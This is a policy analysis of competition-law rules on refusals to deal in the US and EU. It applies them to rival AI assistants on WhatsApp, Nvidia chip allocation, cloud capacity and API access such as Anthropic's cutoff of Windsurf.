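Even a dominant firm can normally choose whom it does business with. Competition law makes an exception for some refusals to deal, where a dominant firm won't supply a rival or customer, or will do so only on unworkable terms. American courts have made this exception so narrow that claimants almost never succeed. The EU's exception is wider, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice widened it again for platforms that a firm builds for others to use. The European Commission relied on that judgment this June when it made Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for free.

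### Bridges, telephone lines and ski lifts

The American doctrine began with *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways controlled the terminals at St Louis and the bridges over the Mississippi there, and other railways could not practically get into the city without them. The Supreme Court let the group keep these facilities but made it open them to other railways on equal terms.

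Taladay, a competition lawyer who contributed to CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), argues that this case is a weak precedent for ordering a single firm to share, because it concerned several companies acting together against outsiders. He traces the first judicial use of the phrase "essential facilities doctrine" to 1977.

The usual American test comes from *MCI Communications v. AT&T* (1983). MCI had built a long-distance telephone network, but it could reach most customers only through local lines that AT&T owned, and AT&T refused to provide some of the connections. A federal appeals court held that this refusal was illegal. It required a claimant to prove four things:

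1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's local network met all four conditions. No newcomer could afford to wire the country's homes and offices a second time, and AT&T could connect MCI without disrupting its own service. Later courts have read "essential" strictly. According to Taladay, one appeals court held that a facility is essential only if its owner can use it to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it, so it isn't enough for an input to be very useful.

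A refusal to share can also break the general law on monopolisation, whether or not the input is an essential facility. Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, treats *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) as the start of the modern law. For years, two rival ski companies in Aspen, Colorado, sold a joint six-day pass to all four local mountains. The larger company, which owned three of them, pulled out after a dispute over how to divide the revenue. Its rival then offered to buy its lift tickets at the full retail price and bundle them with its own, but the larger company refused. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company. A firm that ends a profitable arrangement and turns down sales at its normal price, without a convincing business reason, is probably giving up money to weaken a rival.

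Nearly two decades later, in *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. Verizon had never chosen to share the parts of its network that its rivals wanted, but Congress had required it to in 1996, at regulated prices. Its reluctance to share them was therefore no evidence that it was sacrificing profit to harm anyone.

Justice Scalia also gave three reasons for courts to hesitate before ordering firms to share. Firms may invest less if they expect to have to share the results, courts would have to act as "central planners" by setting prices and other terms, and rivals who have to negotiate with each other may end up colluding. He wrote that the Court had "never recognized" the essential facilities doctrine, and saw no need to adopt or reject it. He thought the doctrine would serve no purpose in this case, because regulators could already order access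 and had acted against Verizon, which had paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to its rivals.

Hovenkamp reports that most US federal appeals courts have demanded so much proof from firms suing over a refusal to share that these firms can hardly win. An AI company bringing such a case would have its best chance if the owner had supplied the asset voluntarily and profitably, and then stopped.

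### Newspapers, television guides and medicine sales

The main European case concerned Oscar Bronner, who published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with a modest circulation. A far larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide scheme for delivering newspapers to homes in the early morning, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. In 1998 the Court of Justice held that a refusal like Mediaprint's is abusive only if three conditions are met, which Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* lists. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm requesting access, the owner must have no objective justification for refusing, and access must be indispensable to the requesting firm's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

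Bronner could still sell newspapers by post and in shops, so access to Mediaprint's delivery scheme was not indispensable. He argued that his circulation was too small to support a scheme of his own, but the Court considered this irrelevant. He would have had to show that a second scheme would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. Under *Bronner*, a start-up therefore has to show that even a competitor as large as the owner could not build a substitute, not just that it can't afford to build one itself.

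If the input is intellectual property, the EU courts also require that the refusal to share it blocks a new product that consumers want. In *Magill*, Irish and British broadcasters each published a weekly guide to their own programmes. When a small Irish publisher, Magill, printed a guide to all their programmes, the broadcasters used their copyright in the listings to stop it. The Court of Justice held in 1995 that this was abusive, because viewers wanted a combined guide and none of the broadcasters offered one.

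The Court developed this condition in *IMS Health* (2004). IMS sold figures on medicine sales in Germany, divided by a map of 1,860 small areas. Drug companies had helped design the map and built their own systems around it, so they were unwilling to buy figures in any other form. A competitor wanted to use the map. The Court held that IMS would have to license the map only if, among other things, the competitor intended to offer new products or services for which there was potential demand, and would not merely copy what IMS already sold. In 2007 a lower EU court relaxed this condition slightly in a case against Microsoft, accepting that a refusal could be abusive if it held back technical development.

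European judges have also made several exceptions to *Bronner*. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) reviews the case law and shows that the strict conditions don't apply when a firm grants access but on unfair terms, or when the infrastructure was built with public money and the firm doesn't own it. In *Slovak Telekom*, one of the cases on unfair terms, a regulator had already ordered the company to share its telephone network, and the Court saw this as a reason not to require that access be indispensable. An existing duty to share therefore helps a claimant in Europe, whereas in *Trinko* it helped the defendant.

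### Android Auto and platforms built for others

The largest exception to *Bronner* came from a dispute about an app for electric cars. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an Android app that helps drivers find and book charging stations. Enel also wanted it to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google offered templates that made other companies' music and messaging apps compatible with Android Auto, but it had none for charging apps and declined to make one, citing security and the cost of assigning staff. Google Maps, which drivers could also use to find charging stations, already worked on Android Auto.

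Enel would have lost under *Bronner*, since drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million anyway, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether *Bronner*'s strict conditions applied.

According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a firm may have to give access to its platform even when access is not indispensable, if it developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-parties to use it". It can be enough that access would make another company's app more attractive to consumers. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU’s Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025) explains the Court's reasoning that an order to share would change the business model on which a firm had invested if it built something purely for itself, but not if it always meant to let others use it.

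The Court also made harm easier to prove. Google said that hardly anyone was affected, because only 0.04% of Italian cars were electric at the time, and that JuicePass had gained users without Android Auto. The Court accepted that such growth could be evidence in Google's favour but held that it did not rule out harm, since competition might have grown faster with access. An authority also doesn't have to define the affected market precisely, as long as it can identify a potential one. This would help authorities in AI cases, where markets are hard to define.

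A platform owner can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible to provide. If neither applies, the owner has to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, even if it is difficult, and can charge a fair and proportionate price that takes account of the owner's costs and leaves it an appropriate benefit.

The Court's wording covers threats to the platform, but it is less clear that a firm could refuse access because of dangers to the public. In an older case, the toolmaker Hilti defended keeping rivals' nails out of its nail guns by arguing that the nails were unsafe. An EU court ruled in 1991 that enforcing safety laws was the job of public authorities, and that a dominant firm should not remove products it considered dangerous on its own initiative. An AI developer would have a stronger case if it had evidence of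 a specific danger that no authority could deal with.

Italy's highest administrative court applied the Android Auto judgment in October 2025, seven years after Enel first asked for access. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that the court upheld the finding against Google but told the competition authority to recalculate the fine. British courts don't have to follow the Android Auto judgment, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

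### Does forced sharing discourage investment?

The most important objection to these rules is that firms may not build things they will have to share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a facility costs £1 billion and has a one in four chance of working. If it works and the owner keeps it to itself, it brings in £5 billion, so the expected revenue is £1.25 billion and the project is worth attempting. If the owner expects to have to share the facility cheaply and earn only £3 billion if it works, the expected revenue is £750 million. A sensible firm then won't build it, and rivals will have no facility to share.

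An access fee that raised the owner's revenue to £4.2 billion would bring the expected revenue to £1.05 billion, and the project would go ahead. But a court setting the fee years later sees only the facility that worked, so it can easily underestimate the risk the owner took and set the fee too low.

Hovenkamp thinks the objection is sound for some refusals and weak for others. He imagines a company that spends a fortune on satellites to provide internet access in rural areas, where it has no competitors. If it won't let other internet providers use the satellites, it is protecting the monopoly that was its reward for building them. Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal, and he would leave it alone unless some other law, such as patent or telecoms law, requires the owner to share. If the company also offers internet telephone calls and blocks rival calling services from its satellites, that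 is a secondary refusal. An order to stop blocking them would let rivals compete in telephone calls while leaving the company's monopoly over internet access intact.

Courts already have rules for firms that use power in one market to shut rivals out of another, most obviously the rules on tying. Hovenkamp would treat secondary refusals to deal, which can shut rivals out in the same way, much like tying. The claimant would have to show that the refusal had closed off an appreciable part of the second market. Hovenkamp says nearly all the complaints about large digital platforms involve secondary refusals. American courts currently apply the same severe standard to primary and secondary refusals, which he thinks protects investment but leads courts to dismiss good cases.

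This seems a better starting point than a single rule for every refusal, but it doesn't fully solve the investment problem. The satellite company may have counted on profits from telephone calls when it decided to launch. The two markets can also merge, as when a product that starts as an add-on begins to replace the one it depends on. In AI, where the same company may sell a model and several products built on it, a court could struggle to tell the two markets apart.

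Other contributors to the CPI Antitrust Chronicle disagree about whether the doctrine is worth saving. Taladay compares it to a zombie and objects that it gives firms rights over property they invested nothing in, usually so that they can compete with the owner. Nachbar makes the more interesting criticism that the doctrine is popular because it lets people skip the hardest question, whether the owner has done anything anticompetitive. He would keep forced access as a remedy for proven misconduct but stop treating a refusal to share as an offence in itself.

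Guggenberger defends the doctrine and argues that a monopolist can have reason to take over neighbouring markets. In a simple case, the owner of the only bridge into a city could charge railways a toll high enough to collect all the available profit, without running any trains itself. It has more reason to run trains if it can't charge the full toll, perhaps because a regulator caps it or because the product is free, or if it fears that a successful railway would one day build another bridge.

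Maurer argues that judges have undervalued sharing itself. They usually ask whether access would increase competition, but a shared network can also be better for all its users, because it connects more people or spreads a large fixed cost more widely. A single set of bridges at St Louis may well have been cheaper than a separate set for each railway. If so, breaking up the owner would be wasteful, and doing nothing would let the owner decide which railways could serve the city. An order to share avoids both problems, provided someone can supervise it.

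Supervision is much easier when the owner already sells access to others, because a court can start from existing prices and technical arrangements. In *Aspen*, the judges could use the retail price of a lift ticket as a benchmark. Hovenkamp expects the most serious practical problems mainly in primary cases, where the owner has often never shared the input with anyone.

### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

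The Commission has now applied the Android Auto judgment to AI. In May 2022 Meta opened an interface that lets businesses of all sizes exchange messages with WhatsApp users. AI companies began using it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. According to Schrepel, Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024 Meta treated the assistants' replies as customer service messages, which were free.

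On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that three smaller companies complained to the Commission: the Interaction Company of California (which makes the Poke.com assistant), the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building its own assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to the new terms, according to escadas's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

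The Commission opened its own investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might order temporary measures. In March Meta replaced the ban with a fee of 4.9 to 13.23 euro cents per message, depending on the country. At those rates, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the assistant's provider about €15 to €40 a month. Few companies could afford that for an assistant they give away. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

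On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before the ban, including free replies, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or for three years at most. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

Because the order is an interim measure, it came less than eight months after the ban, while the JuicePass case took seven years. To impose an interim measure, the Commission needs to show only that the firm appears to have broken the law and that competition urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts this as only the second such order since the current power came into force in 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

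The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) attributes the urgency to the early stage of the market for AI assistants, when small companies can still challenge large ones. WhatsApp could give these companies users quickly, and a ruling several years later might come after the users had settled elsewhere. The Commission could not easily have used the Digital Markets Act. The Act already covers WhatsApp, but according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the Act's duty to open messaging services benefits rival messaging services and does not mention AI assistants.

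### Was access to WhatsApp indispensable?

ChatGPT has its own app and website and became very popular without WhatsApp. If *Bronner* applied, this would probably be enough for Meta to win. The Commission instead reasoned that Meta had built the interface for other companies and kept it open to them until the ban, so "access does not need to be indispensable". It had to show only that Meta had departed from fair competition in a way capable of excluding rivals. It treated the ban as an outright refusal of access, and the fee as equivalent to one.

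Schrepel found no other Commission decision, among the 676 he analysed, that cites the Android Auto judgment. He also thinks the Commission has given past dealings a new role. In older European cases, a firm's past supply to a customer was one consideration within the strict test. One example is a 1974 case in which a chemical company stopped supplying a drug maker. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission relied partly on earlier access to decide that the strict test didn't apply.

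Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable after all. That looks unlikely if the Commission keeps to its published reasoning, but the EU courts could disagree with that reasoning. The June decision is provisional, and the Commission must meet a higher standard of proof to find that Meta broke the law.

Meta told the Commission that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that their assistants strained its systems, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A complete ban on rival assistants is hard to justify on technical grounds, since Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged for the extra load. The fee might have addressed the extra load if it had been closer to the cost of carrying the messages.

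### The price of free access

Meta's complaint about the price is stronger. It said publicly that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. The order does cover OpenAI and Microsoft as well as the start-ups that complained, and protecting small companies does not require subsidizing large ones.

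Schrepel criticises the zero price too. He compared decisions and judgments from 73 European access cases and found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that imposed one. The Android Auto judgment itself allows a platform owner to charge a fair price. He also objects that the Commission has not said what fee would be lawful. Meta knows that its March fee was too high, but not whether a tenth of it would be acceptable.

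The Commission's best defence is that it restored Meta's earlier terms, under which Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies. That is a natural way to preserve competition while an investigation continues, and it avoided a long argument over costs when the Commission needed to act quickly. This defence is convincing for a few months, but less so for three years, during which the number of messages might grow many times over. The Commission could have set a temporary fee based on Meta's costs, or at least explained how it would judge a lower one.

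The decision could also affect firms that have not yet opened their platforms. The Commission reasoned that Meta had already chosen to invest and grant access, so it could not later claim that access would weaken its incentive to invest. That may be true of WhatsApp's interface, but another company deciding whether to open a new product now has to consider that it may be unable to close it again or start charging. Some companies will probably keep their products closed, or begin with a small trial under a contract that sets out future prices. If many do, the rule could reduce the number of open platforms, contrary to its purpose.

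Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The appeal is still pending and does not itself suspend the order. Meta can take some encouragement from *IMS Health*, in which the Commission made an interim order in 2001 to license the map of Germany. According to Steptoe, the court suspended that order within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew it. The Commission's main investigation of Meta also continues, with no deadline.

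### A checklist for any input

The cases suggest eight questions to ask about any input a rival wants, such as chips, a model or data. The answers below are based on EU law, with notes where American law differs.

1. **Is the owner dominant?** If not, it can refuse. American courts usually want a market share above 70%, according to Taladay, and almost never find monopoly power below 50%.
2. **Did the owner build the input for others to use?** If so, a rival in the EU doesn't have to prove that access is indispensable. Past access is good evidence of the owner's purpose. A model that a developer has only ever used internally would normally fall under the stricter *Bronner* test.
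3. **Could anyone else build or buy a substitute?** Under *Bronner*, the claim fails if a competitor of similar size to the owner could. The American test is whether a competitor could practically or reasonably duplicate the facility.
4. **How much would a refusal harm competition?** Under *Bronner*, it must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that wants access. For a platform built for others, it is enough that the refusal could hinder competition.
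5. **Is the input intellectual property?** If *Bronner* applies, the rival will generally also need to offer something new.
6. **Has the owner supplied it before, and at what price?** An American claimant will usually need to show that the owner ended a profitable arrangement. In either system, an earlier price gives a court somewhere to start.
7. **Does another law already require access?** This can help a claimant in Europe, but an American court may leave the matter to the regulator.
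8. **Does the owner have a good reason to refuse?** Security and technical impossibility can justify a refusal if the owner has evidence. If a limit on use or a reasonable fee would solve the problem, a complete ban will be much harder to defend.

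## Could rivals win access to computing power?

Under existing law, an AI developer would probably struggle to make Nvidia sell it chips or make a cloud company rent it capacity. Several companies design AI chips and many more rent them out, so no single supplier looks indispensable. Scarcity makes an order granting access even harder to obtain, because a chip running one company's job can't run another's at the same time. Competition authorities have better tools against the contracts that tie developers to particular clouds.

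### Could Nvidia favour the companies it invests in?

Jing, who worked on AI investigations at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and holds shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, argues in the online journal ProMarket that Nvidia has a reason to supply the companies it part-owns first. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips and owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Customers want more of its best chips than it can supply, so Nvidia has to decide who gets them first. A developer that gets its chips sooner can train a better model sooner and win customers with it. Jing knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the companies it part-owns.

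Nvidia has an incentive to favor developers it partly owns, and a chip shortage makes that incentive stronger. Suppose two developers each offer $30,000 for the same chip, and Nvidia owns a small stake in one of them. Nvidia earns $30,000 from either sale, so it gains more by selling to the developer it partly owns if that raises the value of its stake.

Jing goes further and argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favouritism. That seems too strong, because directors have wide discretion and favouritism has drawbacks for Nvidia. Neglected customers would look for other chips, leaving Nvidia dependent on a few large buyers who could bargain harder. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and the more leading developers it backs, the less it gains by favouring one over another. Developers it has not backed are more likely to lose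 out, including non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, which Jing fears could lose access to chips.

### Would favouritism break the law?

In the United States, the claim would fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act (Jing's article names the Clayton Act by mistake). After *Trinko*, a developer would have to show that Nvidia gave up profitable sales to harm a competitor. In the example above, Nvidia gives up nothing. The developer would have a better case if it had offered $40,000 for the chip and Nvidia had sold it for $30,000 to the company it partly owns. A shortage therefore makes favouritism more harmful to the developer that loses out, and harder to prove unless that developer had offered to pay more.

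The developer could also argue that Nvidia's chips are an essential facility, but under the EU's *Bronner* test it would have to show that even a company as large as Nvidia could not create a substitute. Google and Amazon have already created substitutes, called TPUs and Trainium. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both chips alongside Nvidia's. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs.

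These substitutes are less help to a start-up than to Anthropic. Developers get them mainly by renting from Google and Amazon, which sell AI models of their own. Many developers have also written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to adapt and retest it to switch. France's competition authority warned about this dependence in 2024 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Such switching costs carry little weight in the legal test of whether a substitute is possible at all.

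A claim of discrimination would avoid the problem of substitutes. In the EU, Article 102's examples of abuse include treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. The claimant would only have to show that Nvidia is dominant and that the difference in treatment could distort competition, not that Nvidia's chips are indispensable.

Nvidia's best defence might be a 1978 Court of Justice ruling that a supplier could put its regular customers first in a shortage. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP had cut its deliveries to a Dutch buyer, ABG, much more sharply than its deliveries to other customers. The European Commission called this an abuse, but the Court disagreed because ABG was only an occasional customer. Nvidia could likewise argue that OpenAI gets chips early because it orders a great many every year. To test this argument, an authority would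 need Nvidia's order book, so that it could compare delivery times for customers that placed similar orders at about the same time.

### Where the investigations of Nvidia stand

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) has the power to obtain such records. Its investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The investigation was still under way in November, with no sign of criminal charges, according to a Semafor report summarised by 杨 (2026), in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*.

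The DOJ is also asking about two recent deals. In the first, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other top executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. The deal matters for access to chips because Groq might have become another substitute for Nvidia. The second is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027. The DOJ is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it against rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open.

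LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia may face a lawsuit over schemes that help small cloud companies finance purchases of its chips. These schemes could increase competition in cloud computing by helping small companies challenge Amazon and Microsoft, but they could also make the small companies reluctant to buy chips from anyone else.

French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In July 2026 the official in charge said the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling, and the case was still open in late October. On 4 December, France's competition authority and economy ministry hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities on the inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

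China has tried something close to an access order. In 2020, it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, but required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the approval's conditions. By then, US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China. A company can't satisfy both governments when one requires sales that the other prohibits, so export law may determine who gets chips before competition law can affect the outcome.

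### The British investigation of cloud computing

Most developers depend on the cloud rather than buying chips in large numbers. The CMA finished an investigation of the British cloud market in July 2025 and concluded that competition was "not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK customers' spending on basic computing infrastructure, while Google, in third place, had 5 to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, which the CMA blamed on technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft weakened rival clouds through its terms for licensing software, such as Windows Server, for use on them.

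The group that ran the investigation could have imposed remedies itself. Instead, it recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud services, and suggested starting in early 2026. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies and did not open a strategic market status investigation.

The CMA checked AWS and Microsoft's progress in October. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped their fees for moving data to another provider, connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and begun taking requests for better links between services. The CMA now wants them to make it easier for customers to manage staff logins across several clouds and to move software from one cloud to another. In November it asked developers for evidence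 on both points, with replies due by 3 December (EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026)).

The next check is due in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed what it called a finding that its position in the cloud does not justify designation, but Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full investigation under review. The CMA is pursuing the licensing complaint in its separate case on Microsoft's business software.

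*The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argues that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' directions, and that the CMA needs commitments it can enforce. The CMA can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, but the voluntary commitments produced results within about six months, much sooner than the Google search case produced an order.

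These changes help ordinary businesses more than they help frontier developers. If the fee were five cents per gigabyte, a developer would pay $50,000 to move a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) to another cloud, a trivial part of a training budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Removing the fee helps the developer a little if another cloud has spare chips, but it doesn't make more chips available.

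### Could a developer demand capacity from a cloud company?

In the EU, a developer that Amazon or Microsoft turned away would probably not have to prove that access was indispensable, because cloud companies clearly build their platforms for others to use. On this point, it would have a stronger argument than Enel had in the Android Auto case. But it would have to prove that the cloud company was dominant, and market shares like those in the UK are well below the 50% that usually establishes dominance.

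Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, found that the three largest cloud companies appeared to win an even larger share of the business of supplying computing power to AI developers than of general cloud business. They called this a potential concern but thought that smaller companies had room to grow, partly because fine-tuning and running models don't always require the largest data centres. They judged that the large cloud companies had, on balance, helped competition in AI so far by making it cheaper for developers to get started. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though others have also found a wide range of developers in the market.

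Even direct competitors sometimes rent computing power to each other. SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed this year to supply Anthropic in a deal that Jing values at $45 billion. This weakens the claim that vertically integrated companies will deny their rivals computing power, since a company with spare capacity would rather earn money from it. However, Jing warns that SpaceX might learn when Anthropic trains its models and what it is working on, or threaten to cut its capacity at a critical moment. Jing also warns that SpaceX might compete less aggressively against a customer that pays it so much. An order to supply computing power would address only the threat to cut capacity, which Anthropic could guard against in its contract.

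### How investment ties developers to clouds

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or a claim on future revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to be the developer's exclusive supplier. The developers had promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch and for other companies to obtain computing power and skilled engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that the terms were illegal.

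Jing compares these promises to tying. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that agrees to spend $4 billion of it on the investor's cloud. A smaller cloud company might offer the same computing power for $3.5 billion. The developer would save $500 million by accepting, but it would give up a $5 billion investment that the smaller company can't match, so the smaller company loses the business despite being cheaper.

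Merger control has not stopped these deals. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become control.

The developers have since loosened some of these ties by bargaining. Microsoft was originally OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 it settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October it gave that up too. Days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, which has since agreed to invest in OpenAI as well. OpenAI can now use other clouds, but in October it also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

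By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had named Amazon its main provider of cloud services and training capacity. Anthropic later signed the TPU deal with Google and promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, which agreed at the same time to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The largest developers now each have several suppliers, so they depend less on any one of them than the FTC's staff feared. Smaller cloud companies have gained less, because much of the new business has again gone to companies that can invest billions.

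### Who gives up their chips?

An access order is simplest when the owner can serve a newcomer without taking anything from existing users. Google could make a template for charging apps without removing music apps from Android Auto, but the owner of a full data centre would have to take computing power from existing users to make room for a newcomer.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, of which developer A wants 60,000 and developer B wants 40,000. An authority then orders the owner to admit developer C, which wants 30,000. Total demand is now 130,000 chips, and the fairest-looking solution is to cut everyone by the same proportion. If C expects this, it can get a larger share by asking for twice what it needs.

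| Developer | Chips wanted | Chips received if all are honest | Chips received if C asks for 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 46,000 | 37,500 |
| B | 40,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| C | 30,000 | 23,000 | 37,500 |

By exaggerating, C gets more chips than it wanted. A and B would soon do the same, and the authority would have to judge how many chips each company really needed. Even if everyone is honest, a training run that would have taken A 90 days on 60,000 chips takes about 117 days on 46,000, a serious delay when open-weight rivals are only a few months behind.

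The owner could instead raise the price until the three developers together wanted only 100,000 chips. That would discourage exaggeration, but the chips would go to whichever developers could pay most, and C might get none. If the authority capped the price to protect C, demand would exceed supply again and someone would have to ration the chips. First come, first served would favour A and B, which already have contracts. Reserving chips for small companies would help C, but the authority would then be choosing which companies could train large models.

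An order could cover only new capacity, so that existing users keep their chips. For instance, an authority might require a dominant cloud company to offer a tenth of each new data centre to developers in which it has no stake. The company could plan for the rule before building, but it might also build less or build in another country.

### Alternatives to an access order

A ban on exclusive contracts would be much easier to run, because the authority would not have to set a price or decide who gets served first. It would let smaller cloud companies bid for a developer's business and let the developer leave a supplier that treated it badly. But OpenAI's $250 billion promise shows how a spending commitment can have much the same effect as an exclusivity clause, so the ban would need to limit those commitments too. Limits could backfire if investors then put less money into developers. A moderate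 rule might allow the commitments but cap their length or the share of a developer's computing budget they cover.

Limits on switching costs help companies that use AI more than companies that build frontier models. The British commitments and the EU's new duties for Amazon and Microsoft both make it easier to leave a cloud provider, which should put some pressure on prices, but neither ensures that another provider will have spare capacity.

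Public compute, which a government pays for and allocates, adds capacity for users who might otherwise have none. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is enough for many university projects, but Anthropic's deal with Google covers up to about 180 times as many chips (though the two types are not equivalent). A government still has to choose among applicants, but it can do so openly and without taking chips from anyone's existing contract. It must also buy chips in the same shortage as everyone else, and the money spent on Isambard-AI's chips went to Nvidia.

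## Could rivals win access to frontier models?

A rival would have its best chance of winning access to an API that a developer already sells to others. It would struggle to win the right to train its own model on the API's outputs, or access to a model that the developer has held back, and it would almost certainly fail to get the weights. In each case it would first have to show that the developer was dominant. That is hard when, as the economic consultancy Fideres notes, the best model's lead is usually narrow and short-lived. Even Anthropic's 40% share of business spending at the end of 2025 would be low for a finding of dominance in the EU or the United States.

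### Windsurf and equal access to an API

Windsurf was a start-up that sold a coding assistant, a program that writes and edits software by sending requests to models such as Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. He also said that Windsurf had "wanted to pay them for the full capacity", according to *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*. Windsurf had to look for other companies that could run Claude for it.

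Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude was OpenAI's reported purchase of the company, because it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that computing power was limited, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), and Anthropic wanted to concentrate on customers it expected to keep. But van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025.

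Anthropic was also competing with Windsurf itself, because it had launched its own coding assistant, Claude Code, in February. Windsurf didn't get direct access to Claude 4 when it came out in May, but The American Bazaar reported that the rival assistants Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

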